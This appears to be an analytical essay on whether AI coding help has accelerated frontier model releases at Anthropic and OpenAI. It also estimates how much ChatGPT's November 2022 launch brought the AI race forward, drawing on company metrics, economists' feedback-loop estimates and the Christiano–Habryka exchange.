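SwiftAlerts accepts that other differences between the companies, such as more funding, better management or a decision to release more often, would produce the same pattern. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). OpenAI's computing capacity grew at least threefold in 2025. SwiftAlerts suggests that the hypothesis also predicts that star researchers will move to the fastest companies, as John Jumper did when he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. But hiring a Nobel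 laureate should help a company whether or not its models write code.

### What the companies measure

Anthropic has published the most about its own use of AI. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025. Anthropic's share prospectus puts the figure for September 2026 at more than 90% of "contributions". Infobae points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or say how much of the code people had to correct, and that Anthropic admits no third party has verified several of its metrics. Part of the rise from 80% to 90% could come from a change of definition, because Anthropic said in June that its 80% covered only code merged for production, while its executives' estimates of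 90% or more included scripts and experimental code.

Writing code is only part of AI research and development. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the share of this work led by Claude at under 1% in February and 26% in August, though it used its own models to make the ratings. Eastmoney's *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026) adds that more than 90% of the tasks reached at least the level of "AI collaboration", but Claude worked fully autonomously on none of the research that Anthropic measured.

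Anthropic has also tested whether its models choose research directions well. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, gave models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The models have improved on this test, but they are still a long way from replacing the people who decide what to try.

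In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. That month, the technology writer Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI's results on real research tasks and found little or no improvement.

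Both companies sell the tools described by these figures, so the figures also serve as advertising. Mollick saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, argues that Anthropic has shown only faster coding, entirely under human control. This fairly describes the code figures, but faster coding would bring a release forward if coding were what was delaying it.

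### Why 45 times as much code has not meant 45 times as many models

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much as in 2024. For the third quarter, Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* gives an average of more than 45 times the 2024 amount. Over roughly the same period, the number of Anthropic models that beat the company's previous best rose from three a year to a pace of six or seven a year.

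Some of the extra code is unrelated to the next model. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors in Anthropic's API. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes improved the service but did not speed up any release.

A bigger reason is that speeding up one stage of a process does not shorten the others, a principle known as Amdahl's law. Suppose a company takes 80 days to make a model, with 30 spent on engineering that AI can speed up and 50 on training, experiments and safety tests that it can't. If the engineering goes four times as fast, the model takes 57.5 days. If it goes 45 times as fast, the model still takes more than 50 days. As in this invented example, most of the saving comes early, and later gains in coding speed add very little.

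Anthropic writes that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing more code, and that its staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports on another Anthropic study, in which agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for instructions or approval from people. Work on setting up and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. A faster model would do little to speed up a team whose agents already spend most of their session time waiting.

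Chips are the other limit. Agents can write the code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but the experiments still need chips to run on, and so do the agents. OpenAI's coding models take their computing power from the same research budget as its experiments. AI could ease the shortage by finding ways to train and run models on less computing power, and Anthropic credits Claude with helping to do this. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But Anthropic warns that the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is and should not be read as a speed-up of real training.

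Safety work can also determine when a model is released. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests, and Anthropic postponed pretraining to improve its security. More code would not have helped in either case unless it was for the safety work itself.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI help could still matter much more in future if each model makes the next arrive sooner. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists and researchers worked out how strong this feedback would have to be for the acceleration to be self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue without any growth in staff or chips.

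Their calculation follows a loop with three links:

1. Research effort improves algorithms, which lets a company reach a given capability with less computing power. This efficiency has been roughly tripling each year, and so has research effort. They infer that effort has to double every time efficiency doubles just to keep progress at the same rate, because improvements get harder to find.
2. Better algorithms make more capable models. Using Epoch AI's data, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score.
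3. More capable models add to research effort, by an amount that nobody has measured properly.

For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort, or about 15% per point. To test whether AI helps that much, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Studies from the time of the first model hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. A year later, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency raises research effort by almost half, and the company has to supply the rest with more people and chips.

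The fourfold figure is probably too high. It is the median answer in a poll of 130 Anthropic employees, and the company believes the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's claims, notes how hard it is to get accurate answers from surveys like this. A separate METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point.

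The 15% threshold is also uncertain, and here the error could go the other way. The threshold assumes that efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting post-training and everything else. Using that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below their own figure of 9%. They call the calculation very rough, and they expect each extra point to be worth more as models improve. Their finding that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining is therefore a reasonable best guess that better data could easily overturn. Feedback that isn't self-sustaining can still bring releases forward, though not at an ever-increasing rate.

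Anthropic seems to agree that the big acceleration hasn't happened. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company's amended prospectus expects future models, rather than current ones, to reach its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, perhaps soon. Anthropic also warns that its measurements lag, so it might notice an acceleration only afterwards.

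### When AI help could have started to matter

AI help came too late to explain the faster releases in the first two years after ChatGPT. In 2024, when releases sped up and new records became much more common, Claude wrote at most a few percent of Anthropic's code, and the company's engineers were adding no more code than in 2021.

AI assistance may have sped up releases a little at Anthropic in 2025, when the amount of code per engineer began to climb after Claude Code came out. But reasoning training arrived at the same time, and the first Anthropic model to benefit from it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was released alongside Claude Code, so the finished product played no part in building it. OpenAI was probably using little AI in its research even at the end of the year. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of research computing used for internal coding had grown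 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it was at most 1% in January.

The best evidence for this effect is from 2026, but it comes largely from one company. Anthropic beat its own best model more often than in 2025, but OpenAI didn't, despite the enormous rise in its use of AI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that Anthropic might be starting to accelerate but that it was too early to tell, since Mythos was a single model and might owe its strength to an unusually large increase in training computation. Anthropic was also hiring quickly and buying chips at high prices, and both would have shortened the gaps between its models.

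Early predictions of a runaway pace have not come true so far. In February 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* noted that OpenAI had released a much better coding model in under two months and raised the possibility that the gap would shrink to one month by the third update of the year. That autumn, 75 days passed between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, partly because OpenAI had shelved the version in between.

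Competition also contributed to the use of AI in building new models. OpenAI put more resources into its coding product after Anthropic updated Claude Code in late 2025, and OpenAI's internal use of AI for coding grew rapidly over the following months. Any time this saved OpenAI is therefore partly due to competition. Anthropic's own use of Claude is different, because a company that had built a good programming agent would use it on its own code even without rivals.

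## What would probably have happened without ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI could have gone without launching ChatGPT in several ways, and each would have changed the following years by a different amount. Three are worth keeping apart:

- The March launch. OpenAI doesn't release a chatbot on 30 November 2022. Its first assistant comes out with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days later, and nothing else changes before then.
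- The silent year. OpenAI releases no chat product of its own before 30 November 2023. It goes on selling its models to programmers, and every other company, including Microsoft, does as it likes.
- No free chatbots. No company offers the public a free, general-purpose chatbot before January 2025. Companies still train language models and sell them to businesses.

OpenAI came close to the March launch, since its officials had considered releasing an assistant with GPT-4. The silent year is harder to believe, because OpenAI would have had to hold back while others released chatbots. A world with no free chatbots before 2025 isn't believable, because dozens of companies in several countries would have had to hold back even though each could have gained by going first. Comparing that world with ours still gives an upper limit on how much chatbots have affected the pace of releases.

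After GPT-4 came out, one commentator guessed that without OpenAI the world would have needed another three to seven years to develop something like ChatGPT. That guess includes the effect of several years of OpenAI's research, including its decisions to scale up GPT-2 into GPT-3 and to train models on human ratings. It doesn't help to decide whether launching the finished product in November rather than March made much difference.

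### Claude, trained and held back

Anthropic had the best chance of launching before OpenAI. According to Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, the company finished training Claude, a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, in the summer of 2022. Anthropic was about a year old and had roughly 50 employees. Amodei knew that releasing Claude could make the company rich and famous, but he worried about the consequences, including a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. He decided to keep testing it internally. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

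Anthropic gave a slightly earlier date at the time, in *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023). It wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research. It said it was now deploying Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller". Both dates could be right if Anthropic had a first version in the spring and a finished chatbot in the summer.

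Amodei has grown more confident that the delay was right. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told Perrigo in May 2024. "But it's not totally clear-cut." In a 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, he said that "probably the world gained a few months", but that the delay had been very expensive and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

Holding Claude back gained about a few months if Claude would have caught on as ChatGPT did, which isn't certain. OpenAI had Microsoft's data centres to serve the users who rushed to ChatGPT. Anthropic, a start-up with 50 people, might have impressed programmers and journalists without reaching the general public, in which case holding Claude back gained less time.

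It's also doubtful that Claude stayed secret. Before Reuters reported on the rumour that prompted Altman to hurry, one commentator had guessed that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, though he gave this only about a 30% chance. Reuters' sources make it more likely, although they described only a rumour that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, not a demonstration.

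Whether Anthropic slowed the race depends on what its actions are compared with. If it had released Claude in late summer and the public had taken to it, the rush would have begun about three months earlier than it did. But if Anthropic had never built Claude, Altman would have heard no rumour and OpenAI might have waited until March, three and a half months later than it did. By these dates, building Claude brought the rush forward by slightly more than keeping Claude private delayed the rush. Amodei's account leaves out the effect of building Claude.

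Anthropic had another reason to start selling Claude in early 2023. Its largest backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had gone bankrupt the previous November after investing $500 million, so the company needed customers. Google's investment of about $300 million became public in February. Amodei's explanation, that the race had started anyway, may well be true too.

Someone who discussed Anthropic's release policy with Amodei in late October 2022 understood that the company would train frontier models for research, release only weaker ones, and wait for another company to go first. The critical essay *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the same impression, then dropped the policy without saying so when they released Claude 3 Opus in early 2024. If Anthropic did mean to wait, it would not have gone first in 2023 had OpenAI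 released nothing.

### Rival chatbots in late 2022

Several other companies had a chatbot of some kind by the time ChatGPT came out.

| Product | State at the end of November 2022 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA | Small groups in the United States had been able to try limited demonstrations in an app since August | Wrong answers, and Google's reputation |
| Character.AI, from two former LaMDA researchers | Free public test version since September | Built for talking to invented characters, not for getting work done |
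| Meta's BlenderBot 3 | Free demonstration for American adults since 5 August | A weaker model that gave false and offensive answers |
| Meta's Galactica, for scientific writing | Withdrawn; the demonstration lasted from 15 to 17 November | Invented science in a confident tone |
| Microsoft's Bing with GPT-4 | In development; Microsoft announced it on 7 February 2023 | Not finished, and hard to control |
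| Anthropic's Claude | Trained, but for internal use | Anthropic's own decision |

ChatGPT was not the first free chatbot. Meta had released BlenderBot 3, which was free and fairly general, almost four months earlier, but few people remember it. A rival needed a chatbot good enough that people would keep using it, and companies disagreed with one another, and with outsiders, about what that took.

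Habryka thought the secret was training on human ratings, which he saw as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In this training, people score a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they would score highly. OpenAI had released GPT-3 more than two years before ChatGPT, and the only other company that had set up the same training was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. If he was right, rivals were a long way behind.

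Paul Christiano, who had helped invent the method at OpenAI, gave it less credit. He thought the underlying model was much better than the ones behind earlier chatbots, and that OpenAI had made it easy for ordinary people to try. He had seen comparisons of two OpenAI models in which the one trained on human ratings was only modestly better than the one trained on worked examples.

The evidence since then is mixed. When Microsoft opened Bing's chat feature to testers in February 2023, the chatbot insulted and threatened some of them, and Microsoft soon capped the length of conversations. Habryka took this as a sign that a company without OpenAI's method of training on human ratings couldn't make a chatbot worth selling. But nobody outside Microsoft knew how the company had trained Bing. Christiano pointed out that Bing repeated itself in a way that LaMDA had not in early 2022. Google hadn't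 trained LaMDA on human ratings, so Microsoft may just have done the job badly. DeepMind, Google's sister company, had published Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human ratings, in September 2022, so the method had already spread further than Habryka thought.

Anybody with a credit card could also have built a chatbot on OpenAI's own technology. A few days before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI began selling programmers access to a GPT-3.5 model that it had trained on human ratings. The difficulty was offering the chatbot for free. At three cents per conversation, which fits Altman's figure for ChatGPT, a million conversations a day would cost about $11 million a year, and outsiders would have had to pay OpenAI's price instead of its costs. A well-funded start-up could have afforded that for a while.

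If OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT, another company would probably have launched a good free chatbot during 2023. Microsoft seems the most likely, because it had GPT-4 and wanted to take search customers from Google. Another commentator, writing after GPT-4's release, guessed that Google and others were only about six months from releasing their own. This is conjecture, and the wait could have been longer. Without ChatGPT, people might have seen Bing's threats as a repeat of Galactica's failure, and Google could have concluded that the public still wasn't ready.

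### Estimates from one week to five months

Christiano and Habryka tried to quantify this in an online exchange that began in January 2023, two months after the launch. Their estimates concern when AI reaches human level rather than when companies release products, but the reasoning can be applied to both.

Habryka thought that ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, and that it could easily have been about 50% higher or lower. He attributed half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to products and how well they did. ChatGPT would need to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to match his $10 billion estimate. He raised the estimate by half when the bank UBS estimated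 that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January.

Christiano at first thought it unreasonable to credit one product with $10 billion of investment. By the same reasoning, he argued, GPT-3, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and many other things would deserve as much credit, and together they would explain far more variation than there was. He later partly withdrew this objection. Independent causes push in different directions and partly cancel, so the squares of their effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment could plausibly have varied by $100 billion either way, a hundred separate events could each have moved it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

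Once he understood how broadly Habryka defined AI investment, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2 to 5%. He guessed that this would bring human-level AI forward by a week or two if the increase lasted, and by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he put the total at one to four weeks. He based this mainly on the view that ChatGPT made such an impression because people had badly underestimated what language models could already do, and that they would have realized this anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

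Habryka replied that this money would have more effect than most, perhaps three to five times as much per dollar, because he thought much of it would go directly towards building general AI and not towards applications. Multiplying Christiano's week or two by that gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made an enormous difference to the race, which brought his estimate to eight to 16 weeks.

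Habryka and Christiano had both taken sides before the argument started. Habryka had been saying for two years that training on human ratings would help companies sell AI, so a large effect from ChatGPT would prove him right. Christiano was defending a method he had helped create.

In 2023, a critic told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mostly because OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a competitor. Karnofsky replied that releasing a product some months early doesn't bring advanced AI forward by as many months. He would also have held GPT-4's release date fixed in the estimate, and he thought the established companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed between the two launches. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's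 president, Daniela Amodei, so he wasn't a neutral judge of the company's effects.

The critic answered that a speedup of three to five months was a minimum, because earlier products bring in earlier investment, talent and chip orders, which reinforce one another. Karnofsky didn't see how that could make the speedup larger. He argued that something was going to attract that money and talent sooner or later, and that if everything happens three months earlier, advanced AI also arrives only three months earlier.

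The table below compares these estimates with the 104 days between the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The last column assumes that, without ChatGPT, a chatbot would have launched in March 2023. It shows the share of all later progress that would have had to wait for a chatbot for each estimate to be right.

| Estimate | What the person imagined removing | Delay to advanced AI | Share of the 104 days |
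|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | 7–27% |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's release | 8–16 weeks | 54–108% |
| Karnofsky's critic | Anthropic | 3–5 months | 88–146% |

A share above 100% would require either the kind of snowballing that Karnofsky doubted or a later release of GPT-4 as well. Reuters' sources support half of the critic's case. A rumour about Anthropic does seem to have hurried ChatGPT, but GPT-4 came out in the month OpenAI already had in mind. Habryka's range is possible, but its upper half is unlikely because it requires nearly everything in AI to have waited for ChatGPT, and companies had already finished too much of the work. Christiano's range would fit if only new money and new companies waited, while chips, established companies and research carried on.

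### What 2023 did to their assumptions

Habryka's guess at total investment was too high, though not wildly so. Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index put corporate investment in AI in 2023 at $189 billion, about a fifth less than the year before. Another participant in the exchange had doubted that large companies could spend so much so quickly. He calculated that for four of them to invest $50 billion each, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. He was right to doubt it, since Alphabet's total capital spending in 2023 was well below $50 billion.

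The same index shows funding for generative AI rising about eightfold to $25 billion. Habryka's $10 billion would be nearly half of that increase. That share is plausible, but he had expected most of the extra money to come from inside Google and similar companies, and Alphabet's capital spending barely rose. Google did move staff onto AI, which wouldn't show up in capital spending. Microsoft's January deal with OpenAI could account for all $10 billion, but only part of that deal was due to ChatGPT.

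Christiano and Karnofsky both relied on an assumption about how investors behave. Karnofsky described one possibility in which ChatGPT created as much excitement as investors could act on, and from then on the only limit was how long it took to hire people and place orders. In that case, an earlier launch would have moved everything earlier. In the other possibility, investors respond to how capable AI visibly is, so launching ChatGPT a few months before GPT-4 hardly mattered, because GPT-4 would have been equally impressive without it. He guessed that the truth was in between.

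Some of what happened is consistent with investors responding to what AI models could do. They were funding Anthropic and companies that made image generators before ChatGPT, and they invested far more in later years, as models improved and customers paid for them. Other events, particularly the founding of Mistral and xAI in 2023, look more like a reaction to the launch. The two explanations are very hard to separate because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out only three and a half months apart, and most spending figures cover whole years.

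Chip orders are the best reason to think the timing of ChatGPT's launch mattered, because manufacturers expanded only after they saw the demand. If the demand had appeared in March instead of December, TSMC might have announced its extra packaging capacity in the autumn instead of July, and the chips would have arrived correspondingly later. Enthusiasm alone could not have made up the delay, because the factories would have taken just as long to build.

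Karnofsky also expected politicians to pay attention later if ChatGPT came later, which would partly offset any benefit from a slower race. Perrigo credits ChatGPT with getting regulators' attention, and Amodei testified to the US Senate in July 2023. Without the November launch, that hearing might have been in the autumn. Another commentator worried that if companies had released better models one at a time over a longer period, people might have got used to each of them and never become alarmed. Others thought the public would have become alarmed at about the same level of capability whenever it appeared.

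Regulation prompted by ChatGPT's launch has done little to delay model releases. Companies themselves decided on the long delays of 2026, and Amodei was still asking Congress that year for a compulsory waiting period. The US government's main restriction on the industry, its limits on chip exports to China, began the month before ChatGPT's launch.

Christiano has since said that he was wrong about how fast AI would progress. In an earlier interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In November 2026, he thought there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies didn't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had joined OpenAI's board by then, but was speaking for himself. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that things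 had "moved way faster than I anticipated". He also said that the data were consistent with the pace of AI progress roughly doubling in the previous six to 12 months.

His remarks were about AI progress as a whole, so they weren't a retraction of the estimate of one to four weeks, but they do weaken it. He assumed much slower AI progress when he worked out the effect of an extra 2 to 5% of investment, and he may have underestimated how much investment speeds it up. But the faster progress may also have had nothing to do with ChatGPT. The doubling he described began around the start of 2026, more than three years after the launch, and he attributed much of the risk to AI systems doing AI research.

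### The three histories up to 2026

GPT-4's pretraining, Google's and Anthropic's first language models and Nvidia's H100 would have been the same in all three cases because they came before ChatGPT. The companies' plans for training on human ratings were also well advanced by then. For what happened next, only the second column below is based on documented events, and the rest is conjecture.

| Year | What happened | March launch | Silent year | No free chatbots before 2025 |
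|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 and Bard in March; Mistral and xAI founded | GPT-4 on time; Bard opens by summer; new companies up to three and a half months late | Microsoft or Google starts the rush between February and autumn | GPT-4 reaches programmers and businesses, and most people don't notice |
| 2024 | Big technology companies sharply increase spending; o1 in September | Some new clusters arrive late; o1 on time or nearly | Spending rises some months later, and less of the money goes to OpenAI | Spending grows slowly; OpenAI continues reasoning research on a smaller budget |
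| 2025 | Reasoning models spread; a new flagship every 14 days | The same, a few weeks to three and a half months later | The same, up to nine months later | Free chatbots arrive with far better models than ChatGPT had |
| 2026 | A new flagship every eight days up to July | Every eight to ten days | Every eight to 14 days | Anywhere from eight to 29 days |

The last row needs explaining, since delaying every release by the same amount leaves the gaps between them unchanged. A delay only means that the industry reaches each gap later. By Segreto's count of flagships, the pooled gap roughly halved each year between 2024 and 2026. If everything had run *d* days late, the gap in 2026 would have been about

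8 × 2^(*d*/365)

days. For the full 104 days, that comes to 9.7 days instead of eight. Christiano's one to four weeks would give between 8.1 and 8.4, which no one could detect in the data. The low end of every range in the row assumes that nothing waited for a chatbot, and the high end assumes that everything did.

#### If OpenAI had waited until March

If OpenAI had waited until the March launch, it would not have had the ChatGPT data it used to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts. GPT-4 might have been slightly worse, or come out a few weeks later to make up for it. But the public would have seen GPT-4 without seeing ChatGPT first, and Google's managers might have been even more alarmed than they were. OpenAI would still have had Microsoft's money and several months' lead.

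Anthropic would probably have released Claude at about the same time as it did, or soon after, because GPT-4 would have met Anthropic's condition that the public could already use something better. The rush to order chips would have begun up to three and a half months later, and the models of 2024 would have been delayed too, though the chip shortage makes the exact effect impossible to guess. A company further back in the queue for chips might have been delayed longer than that, and one with its own chips, such as Google, might not have been delayed at all.

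ChatGPT's launch probably affected the number of releases more than it affected capability, because new companies add to the total and founding a company is among the decisions most likely to wait for a public sensation. Without the launch, Mistral's and xAI's first models would have come later, but the time between releases at OpenAI and at Anthropic would barely have changed.

#### If OpenAI had kept quiet for a year

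OpenAI would have lost the most from a year without ChatGPT. Without tens of millions of users, it would have had less to show Microsoft and other investors, and the leading consumer chatbot might now belong to Microsoft or Google. But it would also have needed fewer chips to serve customers, so it could have used more for research. OpenAI might have released fewer models while the industry's total recovered within a year or so.

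The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) suggests that ChatGPT competed with research for resources inside OpenAI. Jerry Tworek, who had led the company's work on reasoning models, left after its leaders refused his requests for more computing power and staff. His departure is weak evidence that reasoning models would have come sooner without ChatGPT, because the dispute came after those models had succeeded, and people familiar with it say that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had a scientific objection to Tworek's approach. Reasoning research grew out of what GPT-4 could do, so it might not have been delayed if ChatGPT had not launched. Without the launch, it would have had less money by 2024 but perhaps more attention.

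#### If nobody had offered a free chatbot

The range of estimates is widest for a world without free chatbots, because it depends on how much the companies could have earned from businesses alone. Anthropic, the closest available test, grew very quickly without leading the consumer market, so programmers and businesses will evidently pay for frontier models. But many of these customers first tried one through ChatGPT, and their managers would have taken longer to convince without that experience.

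How much that delay would have mattered also depends on what limits AI progress. If the limit is the price of computing, companies would have reached today's models at about the same time, and the public would merely have been surprised by them. If the limit is ideas, ChatGPT sped up progress by showing that a large language model with the right training was worth copying. The commentator who set out these two possibilities thought ideas mattered more. Both seem to have mattered since 2022, because the timing of several large releases depended on chips, and the method published with DeepSeek's R1 spread quickly.

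One writer has imagined a history in which nobody founded OpenAI or DeepMind and people discovered language models only in 2025. Banks, hospitals and telephone companies adopt the models quietly, and large firms secretly pay for ever bigger ones. By 2027 the models have nearly caught up with those of our own world, because chips have improved so much. The writer calls it only a story, and it includes some luck, such as chip factories that expand early for other reasons. Without the orders that AI companies actually placed from 2023 on, a company that discovered chatbots in 2025 would have found fewer chips to buy, so a complete catch-up by 2026 seems unlikely.
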